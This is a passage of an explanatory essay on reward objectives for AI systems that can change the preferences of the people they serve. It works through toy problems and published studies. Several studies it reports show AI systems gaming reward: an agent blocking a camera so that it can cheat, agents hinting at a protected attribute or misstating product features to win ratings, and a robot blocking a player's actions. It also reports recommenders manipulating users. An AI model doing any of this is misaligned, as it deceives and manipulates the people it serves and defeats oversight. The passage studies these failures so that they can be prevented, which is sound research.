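The proof uses a policy that does this. It takes the shortest route to the state where influence is possible, takes the influence action, and then behaves like π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so however badly those steps go, their effect on the average reward shrinks to zero as the interaction gets longer. The new policy therefore beats every policy that never influences the person by more than ε per step on average, and its lead in total reward over h steps is more than εh once h is large enough. Because the problem is finite, there are only finitely many alternatives to compare with the new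 policy, and the longest horizon that any of them requires is enough for all of them. Beyond that horizon, no policy that never influences the person can be optimal.

The theorem applies to the user who gets hooked, whose long-run averages are 8 and 5, but not to the user who becomes disillusioned, whose averages are 1 and 5. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because doing nothing returns him to his usual self, but the same arithmetic works for him.

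The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be. If influence reduces reward by 100 at the start and then adds 0.01 per step, it takes 10,000 steps to break even, and a real system might never look that far ahead. The condition is still easy to meet, because it only requires the influenced person to be somewhat easier to please, however they got that way.

### When both selves prefer inaction

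Bob's two selves disagree, so any choice goes against one of them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the two actions change the person's state just as they change Bob's. This person's two selves agree, but maximizing real-time reward goes against what they both want.

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self's rating | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self's rating | 25 | 20 |

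Both selves rate doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing the person, whatever state the person is in. But the influenced self gives everything higher ratings than the other self does. Doing nothing for all four steps earns 5 each time, for a total of 20. Influencing the person three times and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, the best possible score under real-time reward.

Each self would reject that policy if it rated all four steps. The original self gives the policy 5 and inaction 20, while the influenced self gives the policy 85 and inaction 100.

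Carroll and colleagues argue that if a person prefers inaction in every cognitive state they could be in, the system should respect that preference. They acknowledge that someone might see the person in this example as better off influenced, since their reward at each moment rises from five to twenty.

Another, more technical worry is that the original verdict depended entirely on how high the influenced self's ratings were overall. If we subtract 20 from both of those ratings, they become 5 and 0. Each self still ranks the actions as before, but real-time reward now favours doing nothing, by 20 to 5. Methods that learn from people's choices between options, as RLHF usually does, can't be used to determine that overall level, because adding the same number to all of one self's ratings doesn't change any choice that self would make.

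The success with clickbait depends on the same thing. If the disillusioned user rated news 11 and clickbait 10, instead of 1 and 0, they would still prefer news by the same amount, but the best policy would be to disillusion them at once and earn 8 + 11 + 11 + 11 = 41. Clicks put everybody on one scale, because one click counts as much as another, but that scale measures clicking, and there is no particular reason to think that a person who clicks twice as much is twice as well off.

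### Can ratings from different selves be added up?

Someone committed to real-time reward could accept all of this and still defend the verdict on Bob. They could argue that, if the numbers are right, the system ought to cause one horrible step for the sake of many happy ones, and that anyone who finds this repugnant must not really believe the numbers.

Carroll and colleagues reply that the defence rests on two assumptions, both of which philosophers and economists dispute. The first is that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments. They acknowledge that all eight of their own objectives are built on sums, so they can't press this objection very hard. The second is that a 100 from Bob the believer means the same as a 100 from usual Bob, and they don't take a side on this. Even if the comparison makes sense in principle, a reward-learning method would have to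 be accurate enough to make it.

The defender might then say that usual Bob's −100 is too mild. If he truly dreads becoming a believer, his rating should reflect all the years he would spend as one. With a horizon of ten, for example, any rating below −800 for the first step would make influence a losing policy. But if usual Bob can choose his rating to change the result, so can Bob the believer, who could raise his own from 100 to 200 and make influence the better policy again. Usual Bob would then need to go below −1,700, and the two could keep escalating forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

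This reply convincingly shows that nobody has established that real-time reward is correct, but it doesn't show that the objective is wrong about Bob. Much of the feeling that it must be wrong comes from the story. The same ratings also describe a personal trainer who nudges a tired woman off the sofa, and in that case real-time reward's evaluation looks quite reasonable.

### YouTube's longer horizon

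YouTube is the best-known case of a company lengthening the horizon. Citing a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen of Google, Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that a test of the idea succeeded. This is what the original clickbait problem predicts. Boutilier, in *Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems*, also describes a large-scale experiment at YouTube that used SlateQ, a technique that makes Q-learning workable for a recommender that shows several items at once.

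Chen's description of the new algorithm caused some alarm. The New Statesman quotes her telling a conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state", as opposed to recommending familiar content. The remark had appeared in "The Making of a YouTube Radical", a New York Times feature about one user's YouTube history. The algorithm was supposed to broaden people's tastes so that they would later spend more time on the site, which is influence in the sense used here. This isn't evidence that the system radicalised anyone. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies.

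### How retraining can make a myopic system far-sighted

It is also hard to tell how far ahead a recommender optimizes. In 2016 YouTube was choosing videos by their predicted effect on watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system can gradually become far-sighted as its engineers keep retraining the prediction on fresh data, even though it seems myopic because it makes one choice at a time and never plans a sequence.

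In this example, the user who gets hooked has sessions of four steps. At first, the feed usually picks the item with the highest immediate rating, which is news for normal users and clickbait for hooked ones, but it occasionally shows a random item. The engineers see in the logs that ratings add up to 20 in sessions that open with news and 3 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 27 in the few that open with clickbait. They retrain the system to pick the item with the highest expected total rating for the rest of the session. It then starts opening with clickbait, although nobody has asked it to plan ahead.

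The same procedure helps the user who loses trust. The feed initially opens with clickbait, and those sessions total 11. Sessions that happen to open with news switch to clickbait at the second step and total 5 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 15. After retraining, the feed shows news at every step but the last, which is the best policy under real-time reward.

Repeatedly measuring the long-term results of the current policy and then picking the items with the best measured results is called policy iteration, a classic way to solve reinforcement learning problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, it leads to the policy that a far-sighted planner would choose. The horizon that matters is then the longest one in the metric, whatever the system does at each step.

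Real recommenders don't fit this picture neatly, because their users and catalogues keep changing, their predictions are noisy, and other software filters and reorders what they pick. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had studied how much this weakens the effect. Still, a company can't show that its feed is myopic just by pointing out that the feed chooses one item at a time.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

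More recent work tries to keep the safety of a short horizon without the short-sighted behaviour. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on the reward for its next action alone. The foresight comes from an overseer, who adds a bonus for actions that seem likely to turn out well:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

This approach can keep both clickbait users on news, which no discount factor could do. Suppose the overseer expects clickbait to cause trouble and gives news a bonus of 4. News then scores 9 for both normal users, while clickbait scores 8 for the one who would lose trust and 3 for the one who would get hooked. However, the overseer's opinion is now part of the reward, so the feed no longer follows the user's ratings alone.

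Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on agents that tamper with their own evaluation. None of these tests involves a person whose preferences change. In one test, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one block and then putting both blocks in the hole. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to learn this trick, and the fully myopic agent never did. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast from the published data for a neural-network version, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the myopic agent never cheated.

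The bonus has to be a forecast rather than a measured result. In a test with loan applications, the researchers let a frozen model finish each task and used the measured result as the approval. The agent was supposed to summarise each application without revealing the applicant's nationality, but it learned to hint at the nationality through the summary's tone because the frozen model's decisions then scored higher. Training on measured session totals, as in the retraining example, similarly lets later results influence a myopic system.

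Good forecasts are also hard to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, and in the best run the agent never cheated but did the task correctly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's agents had very little training, which probably explains the low score more than any weakness of learned overseers does.

The method also doesn't help when a single action is enough to earn undeserved reward. For example, a chatbot can get a good rating for a reply by flattering the user in it. Clickbait without the bonus has the same problem, since its reward of 8 arrives immediately. The agent also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions, whether or not they are good.

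### Users who steer the feed

If users can see what a feed is doing, perhaps they can train it themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who want to do this but have limited self-control. They choose deliberately whether to open an item, but how long they then stay depends on impulse. The feed maximises the time they spend. One kind of item is tempting and holds everyone for longer, while another kind is more rewarding for some users. Those users can refuse the tempting item to show the feed what they really want, but they get nothing from that step.

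Suppose such a user gets 4 from the tempting item and 5 from the better one, and users like her are too rare for the feed to cater to them by default. If she always accepts, she gets 4 at every step. If she refuses once, she gets 0 now and 5 at every step afterwards. Refusing is worth it if her own discount factor is above 4/5. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

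$$\frac{r_{\text{better}}}{r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{tempting}}}=\frac{5}{5-4}=5\ \text{steps}$$

Users who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and the feed has in effect trained them. The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead a user has to look to turn the item down. With rewards of 4.9 and 5, the user would have to look 50 steps ahead.

Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest would help, provided pressing it takes the user a little effort. She could then signal disinterest without refusing the item. If the tempting item holds her twice as long as the better one and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

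This result is useful to designers, but it depends on the user knowing what she wants, and the model keeps each user's interests fixed for the whole session. The user who gets hooked could protect herself only at the start. Once hooked, she would rate clickbait 8 and news 0, so if she steered the feed at all, she would steer it towards more clickbait.

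## Rewarding what the person wanted at the start, or would have wanted without the system

Under real-time reward, a system can raise its total reward by making a person easier to please, because the changed person gives the later ratings. This incentive seems to disappear if the ratings come from someone the system can't change. Initial reward uses the person as they were at the start. Natural reward uses the person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing, and privileged reward uses one cognitive state that the designer has picked.

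Fixed ratings avoid several of the failures of real-time reward. Usual Bob rates four steps of conspiracy theories −400 and four steps of inaction 40, so under initial reward the system leaves him alone at every horizon. It also shows news to the user whom clickbait would hook. Their original ratings make four steps of news worth 20 and four of clickbait 12, and the higher rating they would give clickbait once hooked doesn't count.

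The overall level of a self's ratings also stops mattering. If a learning method sets all of one self's ratings 20 points too high, real-time reward can favour turning the person into that self. Under the three objectives here, the system can't affect which self rates which step, so the error adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change any decision.

### Methods that come close

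If a developer learns a reward model once from a person's feedback, then trains a system to maximise it over long interactions, the developer is roughly using initial reward. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The trained chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that ordinary RLHF also fixes its reward signal when the company collects the data. But that signal blends the judgements of many annotators, so it doesn't capture any one user's starting point.

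*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar idea for a different problem, that of agents interfering with the process that produces their reward. In its running example, an agent earns a point for each diamond in a goal area and loses one for each rock. If rocks were easier to push, an agent that maximises the reward it observes would, given the chance, rewrite its reward function so that rocks count as diamonds. One remedy is to make the agent score every plan by its current reward function. That function still deducts a point for each rock, so the agent gains nothing from the rewrite.

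The variant closest to initial reward is the "TI-unaware" agent, where TI stands for time inconsistency. (The revised version of the paper calls it "TI-ignoring".) At each step t, it takes the first action of the plan that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\theta_t}(t)+R_{\theta_t}(t+1)+\cdots+R_{\theta_t}(t+H-1)\big]$$

The subscript on R stays at $\theta_t$ throughout the sum, so the agent plans as if the current ratings will not change. At the next step, it plans again using the ratings at that time.

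The proposal most similar to natural reward is "path-specific objectives", which Sebastian Farquhar and others introduced in 2022. The designer marks part of the world as off limits, such as a user's preferences, and the system earns reward only for effects it doesn't produce by changing that part. In the version that Carroll and colleagues match to natural reward, the system scores its actions as if the user's preferences had developed as they would have without it.

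Privileged reward resembles the ideal-observer theories of moral philosophy. Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) knows and perceives everything, while Richard Brandt's is only well informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) would have an AI follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can put a person into such a state and ask for ratings, so a designer would have to estimate the ratings. Reward-learning methods that correct for known biases are a modest step in this direction. For example, they might treat eating a donut after resolving not to as a lapse.

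### Derek and the news reader

With a horizon of four steps, initial reward gives bad results in both of the main problems.

| Policy | Score under initial reward | Person's ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always influence Derek | 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 0 − 10 − 10 − 10 = −30 |
| Leave Derek alone | 0 | 0 |
| Always show clickbait | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32 | 8 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 8 |
| Always show news | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 |

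The assistant keeps Derek in poetry for three steps out of four because ambitious Derek rates each of those steps +10, even though Derek is no longer ambitious by then. The feed always shows clickbait because a normal user would rate it 8 every time, although the real user stopped trusting the feed after the first item.

The score doesn't count the changed person's misery, so nothing limits how bad it can get. If unhappy Derek rated a poet's life −1,000 instead of −10, the best policy under initial reward would be the same, and he would live through a total of −3,000. Carroll and colleagues make this point in general terms.

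The clickbait result arises partly because ratings in the model depend on the outside state and the action, but not on the condition of the person who receives the action. The normal user therefore has to rate clickbait 8 whether or not they would still trust the feed. If they could instead rate clickbait 8 for a trusting self and 0 for a disillusioned one, and news 5 and 1 respectively, their ratings would match the ones the user gives in real time. The best policy under initial reward would then be to show news until the last step, for a total of 23. This change would not help Derek, who wants to be a poet even at the steps when he will be unhappy.

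An assistant that plans afresh at every step, as the TI-unaware agent does, pushes ambitious Derek into poetry. Once he is an unhappy poet, his current ratings favour stopping, so the assistant stops, and at the next step he is ambitious and not a poet again. Over four steps he is a poet twice and rates his life −20 in total, and the cycle continues forever. He is less miserable than he would be as a permanent poet, but it's hard to believe that either version of Derek would ask for this. A feed that works the same way shows clickbait once and then news, and the user's ratings total 11, the same as with the myopic feed.

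### People who would have changed anyway

Natural reward gives the same scores as initial reward in both problems, because neither Derek nor the user changes if the system does nothing. The two objectives differ only when the person would have changed without the system.

Charlie is such a person. Suppose he initially rates agreement with his unhealthy thoughts 5 and a challenge to them 2. Left alone, he would have second thoughts by step 3, and would then rate agreement 1 and a challenge 6. Under initial reward, the chatbot agrees with him at all four steps, for a score of 20. Under natural reward, it agrees twice and then challenges him twice, for 5 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 22. This is an improvement, but if the two steps of agreement have stopped him from having second thoughts, the chatbot then challenges him when he doesn't want it to, because it is rewarded according to the ratings he would have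 given if left alone.

If Charlie would never have questioned those thoughts on his own, the chatbot would agree with him indefinitely under natural reward. Carroll and colleagues describe this as giving up on improvement beyond what would happen anyway. That is a serious drawback in a therapy chatbot, since the people who most need therapy are often those who won't get better without it.

Natural reward also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If the feed by default picks news or clickbait at random with equal probability, the chance that its user would still be normal halves at every step, which changes the scores.

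| Step | Chance of still being normal under the default | News scores | Clickbait scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1 |

The best policy is now clickbait for two steps, either item at step 3, and news at step 4. If the default is clickbait at every step, the best policy is clickbait once and then news. So the best policy under natural reward uses less clickbait when the default feed is worse, because the imaginary user who gives the ratings has already lost patience with clickbait. This is strange for an objective meant to protect people from influence.

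### Picking the right judge

Privileged reward lets the designer avoid all of this by choosing better preferences to score the system against. A natural choice is the preferences the person had at the start, or would have had without the system, but that rule does poorly in these problems.

| Problem | Original self's ratings favour | Changed self's ratings favour | Carroll and colleagues prefer |
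|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | inaction | conspiracy theories | inaction |
| Writer's curse | influence | inaction | inaction |
| Clickbait | clickbait | news | news |

The original self gives the better answer for Bob, but for Derek and the news reader, the better answer comes from the self each would have become if the system had damaged them. If the assistant follows the ratings that unhappy Derek would give, it never makes Derek unhappy, so the version of him whose ratings it follows never exists.

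No rule based on who came first or who escaped influence picks the right judge in all three problems. The designer has to choose a judge for each problem, which is possible for three toy problems but not for a general assistant that faces thousands of situations nobody has thought about. An ideal observer might get all of them right, but the designer would then have to estimate what the ideal observer would say. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to privileged reward when the designer has chosen well, but they object that the objective doesn't help the designer choose.

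### Side effects and incentives

The argument for fixed ratings was that a system has no reason to change people if the changes never raise its score. In a sense, this is true of both problems, because the harm in each is a side effect. Ambitious Derek's ratings depend only on whether Derek is a poet. If he could be a poet and stay ambitious, the assistant would still score 30. His unhappiness adds nothing to the score, and he becomes unhappy only because every way of making him a poet involves it. Similarly, the feed would still score 32 for four steps of clickbait if the user never lost trust.

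Everitt and colleagues have a precise way to express this. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event in turn increases its reward. To find such goals, they draw a causal influence diagram, in which nodes stand for the agent's decisions, the things it can affect and its reward, and arrows show what influences what. Something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Under real-time reward, clickbait has such a path through the person:

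item shown → user's cognitive state → next rating

Under initial reward, the diagram still has an arrow from the item to the user's cognitive state, but no arrow from that state to a rating, so it rules out an instrumental goal to disillusion the user. A path through that state to a rating would show only that such a goal is possible, because the model's numbers could still make the effect zero.

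Carroll and colleagues compare their definition of an incentive with a narrower, causal one, under which an incentive exists if setting the person's cognitive states directly could change the score. In clickbait under initial reward, the total stays at 32 even if someone resets the user to normal after every item, so there is no incentive by the causal definition. There is still one by the paper's own definition, because every best policy disillusions the user and inaction wouldn't.

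The definitions can also differ in the opposite direction. A feed that maximises real-time reward in an endless interaction, with a discount factor above 3/7, shows news forever and never changes the user, so it has no influence incentive in the paper's sense. But its score would fall if the user became disillusioned, so by the causal definition it has an incentive to control the user's state by keeping them trusting.

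The causal definition is better for predicting how a system would respond to obstacles. If a friend found a way to make Derek happy as a poet, an assistant using initial reward would have no reason to interfere, but a system that benefited from his unhappiness might well interfere. The paper's definition is better for judging whether people will come to harm, because Derek is equally miserable whether or not the assistant gains from it.

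Methods that remove only the causal kind of incentive assume that side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this assumption "stability" and show with a simulated recommender that it can fail. Carroll and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their broader definition. The writer's curse also supports that definition, because even careful attention to the system's intentions would not help Derek.

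### Reward lock-in

In the examples so far, initial reward has led the system to change people who would have been better left alone. It can also lead the system to prevent changes that ought to happen. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, meaning that a system unnaturally keeps one person in one cognitive state over the course of an interaction. They adapted the term from other writers, who use it for whole societies whose values become fixed.

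Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. According to his ratings at that point, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step, which keeps him a believer. If he somehow returned to his usual self, he would rate them −100, but the system would keep showing them because it still uses his earlier ratings, and by the next step he would believe in them again.

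Updating the reward model from time to time may not help. If the engineers ask Bob for new feedback while he is a believer, he will tell them to carry on.

With Bob, lock-in is again a side effect, since the system's score comes from the conspiracy theories themselves. But it can also be a real goal, as in another of the paper's examples, where a robot and a human player make soup together in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The player cares about the team's score and also has a preference between two jobs, putting onions in pots and delivering finished soups. Doing either job makes them like it more. Suppose the player starts out liking only deliveries. Putting a single onion in a pot would shift their preference halfway towards onions, and they would then deliver less soup. That would be a loss by their initial ratings, so the robot blocks them from using the onion, even when using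 it would raise the team's score.

Here the player's cognitive state affects what the player does, and what the player does affects the score. The path through the person is back:

robot's action → player's preference → player's behaviour → score

This is a serious gap in the original argument for initial reward. Fixing the ratings stops changes in the person's preferences from affecting the score only if those changes never lead the person to act differently in ways that the old ratings cover. This condition holds in the clickbait and writer's curse models, but most real assistants work with people who act for themselves.

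### What old preferences cost in a changing society

Lock-in can also affect large numbers of people at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models users whose circumstances keep changing, each with a personal assistant that has learned their values. Three quantities matter for a single user. V stands for the values the user holds, M for the assistant's model of those values, and E for the values that would suit present circumstances. They change according to

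$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M)$$

The user learns from circumstances at rate w, and the assistant updates its model of the user at rate λ. In these equations, α measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that model, although the paper calls it "alignment strength".

If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user ends up a fixed distance behind them. Measured in time steps, the lag is

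$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}$$

With the paper's default values, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind, twice the lag of 20 steps without the assistant's pull. The assistant's model is 50 steps behind. A theorem in the paper shows that the combined error of user and assistant always grows with α, so the best constant pull is zero.

Initial reward corresponds to the extreme case of λ = 0, where the assistant learns the user's values once and never updates them. With the same α and w, the user's values then change a third as fast as their circumstances, so the lag grows without limit.

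Sudden changes are even harder to adapt to. In one simulation, suitable values jump a long way at step 30. Users with a weak pull (α = 0.1) recover quickly, but those with a strong pull (α = 0.5) stay badly adapted for the rest of the run. They keep using their assistants heavily, because usage depends on how well the assistant agrees with the user, and their values and the assistant's are outdated in the same way.

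The paper then lets institutions respond to what people value, which slows change further. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, society changes at half the pace outside developments alone would set. Adding assistants with α = λ reduces this to a third. The paper calls the effect "double stagnation".

These results assume that assistants pull people towards their old values, and don't show that a system trained on initial reward would do this. An assistant that maximises initial reward changes people in whatever direction earns the most of it, which in Derek's case is away from his original self. The model also assumes that new circumstances always call for better values. Its authors acknowledge that this is sometimes false, and that attachment to old preferences might protect people from a harmful shift, such as one that erodes human rights. The model's equations would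 still treat that protection as a loss.

### Whether an aim keeps its authority

The disagreement about Derek is over whether an aim still counts once the person no longer has it. Parfit's Present-aim Theory implies that it doesn't, because a person's reasons depend on what they want or value at the time of acting. Carroll and colleagues describe initial reward as broadly equivalent to this theory, perhaps with replanning.

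Parfit's theory supports Derek's ambition at step 1, because that is what he wants then. By step 3 he wants to stop, and the theory supports stopping. Initial reward still enforces the aim from step 1, which makes it closer to a theory of past aims. The TI-unaware assistant follows Parfit's theory more faithfully, because it always acts on what Derek wants now, but it sends him in and out of poetry forever. This suggests that an assistant needs more than a person's present aims to help them over many years, though it doesn't refute Parfit's theory, which is about what a person has reason to do.

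Someone who sides with ambitious Derek can argue that he knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, so his later unhappiness can't show that he made a mistake. Dropping an aim whenever the person loses it is also dangerous in practice, because an assistant could then escape any difficult request by talking the person out of it. Alice told her assistant to refuse her future requests for junk food because she expected to change her mind.

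A defender of unhappy Derek can reply that knowing about a life in advance is different from living it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher L. A. Paul's view that some experiences change people in ways they can't fully foresee. Ambitious Derek may have accepted unhappiness as an idea without knowing what it would be like. Even if he did know, unhappy Derek is the one who has to live with it. People may sacrifice their own comfort for poetry, but an assistant that overrules Derek's present objections for the sake of his earlier enthusiasm is sacrificing the comfort of a man who no longer agrees to it.

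The reply is persuasive about Derek, because he changed his mind after experiencing the life he asked for. It is weaker for Alice, whose later request may reflect only a passing appetite, and weaker still for Bob, whose new opinions come from the system's own influence. A past aim seems to deserve more weight when there is reason to distrust what replaced it. Initial reward can't distinguish these cases, since it gives the old aim full weight in all three. Combining the ratings of several selves would at least avoid that extreme.

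### Means mistaken for ends

The fault could instead lie in the ratings, if ambitious Derek's +10 never measured what he ultimately wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that confuse means with ends. In its example, a woman could choose vegetables over ice cream for either of two reasons. If she likes the taste, an assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them only for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

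They use a problem with three states to show how much damage this can do. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. When it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move to the *terminal goal*, where it earns a large reward M before it returns to the common state.

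If M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a full trip lasts 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward function gives the instrumental goal 1 instead of −1, because the person was pleased to see the agent get that far. Full trips then earn 21 every 102 steps under the learned function, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

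Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however slight the confusion, provided that M is large enough and ε small enough. They define the confusion as a mixture,

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

up to a change of scale and level. Here r is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the learned one, and $V_*$ is the *value* of a state, meaning how much reward a person can expect to follow from it. The share β can be as small as one likes, as long as it stays fixed while M grows and ε shrinks.

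A standard method of reward learning can produce the confusion on its own. It infers reward from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, on the assumption that they judge only the reward within each clip. If people also consider what a clip leads to, the method learns $V_*$ instead of r when clips last a single step, and a blend of the two when clips are longer.

This fits clickbait fairly well. People click on a headline because they expect a good article, so the click measures anticipated reward, and a method that treats the click as reward will credit the headline regardless of the article's quality. But in the three-state problem the person's expectations are accurate and the agent fails to follow through, whereas the news reader's expectations are wrong.

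Derek fits the diagnosis only if he wants to be a poet because he thinks it will make him happy. His +10 would then be for a means to happiness, and a method that identified happiness as his real end would leave him alone. He would also have no reason to refuse another career that would make him just as happy as he hopes poetry would. But Derek would refuse, because in Parfit's story he wants poetry itself.

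In practice, a reward-learning method might fail to tell these two men apart, since both apply for the same writing courses. Better methods would help the man who is wrong about what will make him happy, and he may well be the more common case. They wouldn't help Derek, because his ends change when he becomes a poet, and the three-state problem assumes a single true reward function that never changes.

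## Rewarding what the person approves of afterwards

Initial reward uses the person's ratings from before they have experienced anything the system does. Final reward uses the ratings they give every step once the interaction is over, including steps they lived through in a different frame of mind. This is appealing because people are often best able to judge a job or a holiday once they have had it. Carroll and colleagues give a similar reason, that people generally refine their wants and judgements over time.

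### Why a later verdict can be better

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two versions of a shopping chatbot, one trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had also seen how the purchase turned out. The chatbot could see the features of three products but the customer couldn't, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to ask. During training, a larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

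The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each used one of the two versions. Participants rated their version out of 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had found out whether the product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used these returns to calculate the regret rate.

| Chatbot learned from | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
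|---|---|---|---|
| immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People liked both versions about equally at first, so their early ratings didn't show which advice was good. Liang and colleagues explain that a rater who predicts how a purchase will turn out relies on beliefs that the chatbot can inflate. With hindsight, the rater sees an outcome simulated without using the chatbot's claims, so lying about the resolution doesn't help the chatbot.

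This is good evidence for rewarding later approval when the person's wants stay the same. The customer needs 8K before and after the purchase, and only their beliefs change. The chatbot can't make them happy with a worse television, whereas Derek's assistant can change what Derek wants.

### Choosing the judge

When nothing in a problem is random, a system that maximises final reward can find its best policy in two stages. For each cognitive state θ, it finds the policy that θ would rate highest among those that leave the person in θ. It then compares the results and picks the highest:

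$$\max_{\theta}\ \left[\ \max_{\pi\ \text{ending in}\ \theta} EU_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

The outer maximum is a choice of judge. With a horizon of four steps, the options are:

| Judge at the end | Best policy that ends with this judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| normal user | always show news | 20 |
| disillusioned user | show clickbait once and news three times | 3 |
| ambitious Derek | influence him three times, then do nothing | 30 |
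| unhappy Derek | do nothing three times, then influence him | 0 |

The feed always shows news, which is the outcome Carroll and colleagues want. It even avoids clickbait at the last step, where a feed using real-time reward would show it. Clickbait at that step would leave a disillusioned user to rate all four steps, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3.

This good result depends on when the feed asks for the verdict. If it asked just before the last item took effect, the user would still be normal and would give 5 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 23, so the best policy would again end with clickbait. A survey that appears before disappointment sets in has the same flaw as the immediate ratings in the shopping experiment.

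The result is much worse in the writer's curse. The assistant pushes Derek at the first three steps, so he is a poet at steps 2, 3 and 4 and rates each of them −10 at the time. At step 4 the assistant stops pushing, and Derek leaves poetry and regains his ambition. He now rates each of his three steps as a poet +10, for a total of +30, although his ratings at the time added up to −30.

A fourth push would have left those four steps unchanged, but unhappy Derek would have judged them and the score would have been −30. The last action is therefore worth 60 points only because it replaces the judge. Over 100 steps, the same policy would keep Derek miserable for 99 of them and score +990.

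For Derek, final reward is hardly different from initial reward. Both keep him in poetry for three steps, but under final reward the assistant has to let him leave poetry at the end, while under initial reward its last action doesn't affect the score.

A defender of final reward could fairly object that the real Derek would remember how unhappy he was. People trust hindsight because experience teaches them something, but the model has only two cognitive states and returns Derek to the one he started in, so he has learned nothing when he gives his verdict. If a wiser Derek rated his years of poetry below 0, the best policy would be to leave him alone. But the trick would still work if he gave those years any positive rating, and people do look back fondly on years they hated at the time.

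### Judges who are easy to please

Carroll and colleagues say final reward gives carte blanche for influence, because the preferences of the person's earlier selves don't count. Under real-time reward, converting Bob to conspiracy theories scores higher than doing nothing only if the horizon is at least three steps, because his usual self rates the first step. Under final reward, Bob rates that step as a believer, so even with a horizon of one step, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

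Final reward has a similar problem in the clickbait example. After one item of clickbait, the user is hooked and rates that same item 8, so a feed using final reward chooses clickbait at every horizon. Shortening the horizon protects both Bob and this user under real-time reward, but it doesn't help this user under final reward.

The robot in the soup-making game has a subtler way to earn reward. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes handling onions has more to enjoy than one who prefers deliveries. If the player initially prefers deliveries, the robot can block the plates until they give up and carry onions instead, which they then come to like. Carroll and colleagues find this incentive under both real-time and final reward.

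In the original clickbait problem, clickbait fails to raise the score only because the disillusioned user is hard to please. If that user rated news 11 and clickbait 10, a single item of clickbait would raise the score from 20 to 43.

### What chatbot training rewards

Standard RLHF also relies on judgments made afterwards, because annotators choose between finished replies. Carroll and colleagues argue that it resembles either final or myopic reward, depending on what counts as a step.

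A language model writes its reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If each token counts as a step, the annotator gives final reward, because their opinion can shift as they read and they judge the whole reply from the cognitive state the last token leaves them in. If the whole reply counts as one step, the closest match is myopic reward.

| What people judge | One step | Closest objective |
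|---|---|---|
| a finished reply | a token | final reward |
| a finished reply | a reply | myopic reward |
| a whole conversation, once it is over | a reply | final reward |
| a clip of an agent's whole task, as in some early RLHF | an action | final reward |

The first two rows describe the same training, but the choice between them matters when reading a reply can change the reader's opinion of it. Annotators judge a reply after reading it, so final reward seems the better description whenever replies are persuasive. Carroll and colleagues allow for this even when a reply is a single step, saying that the learned ratings could come from the state before or after it.

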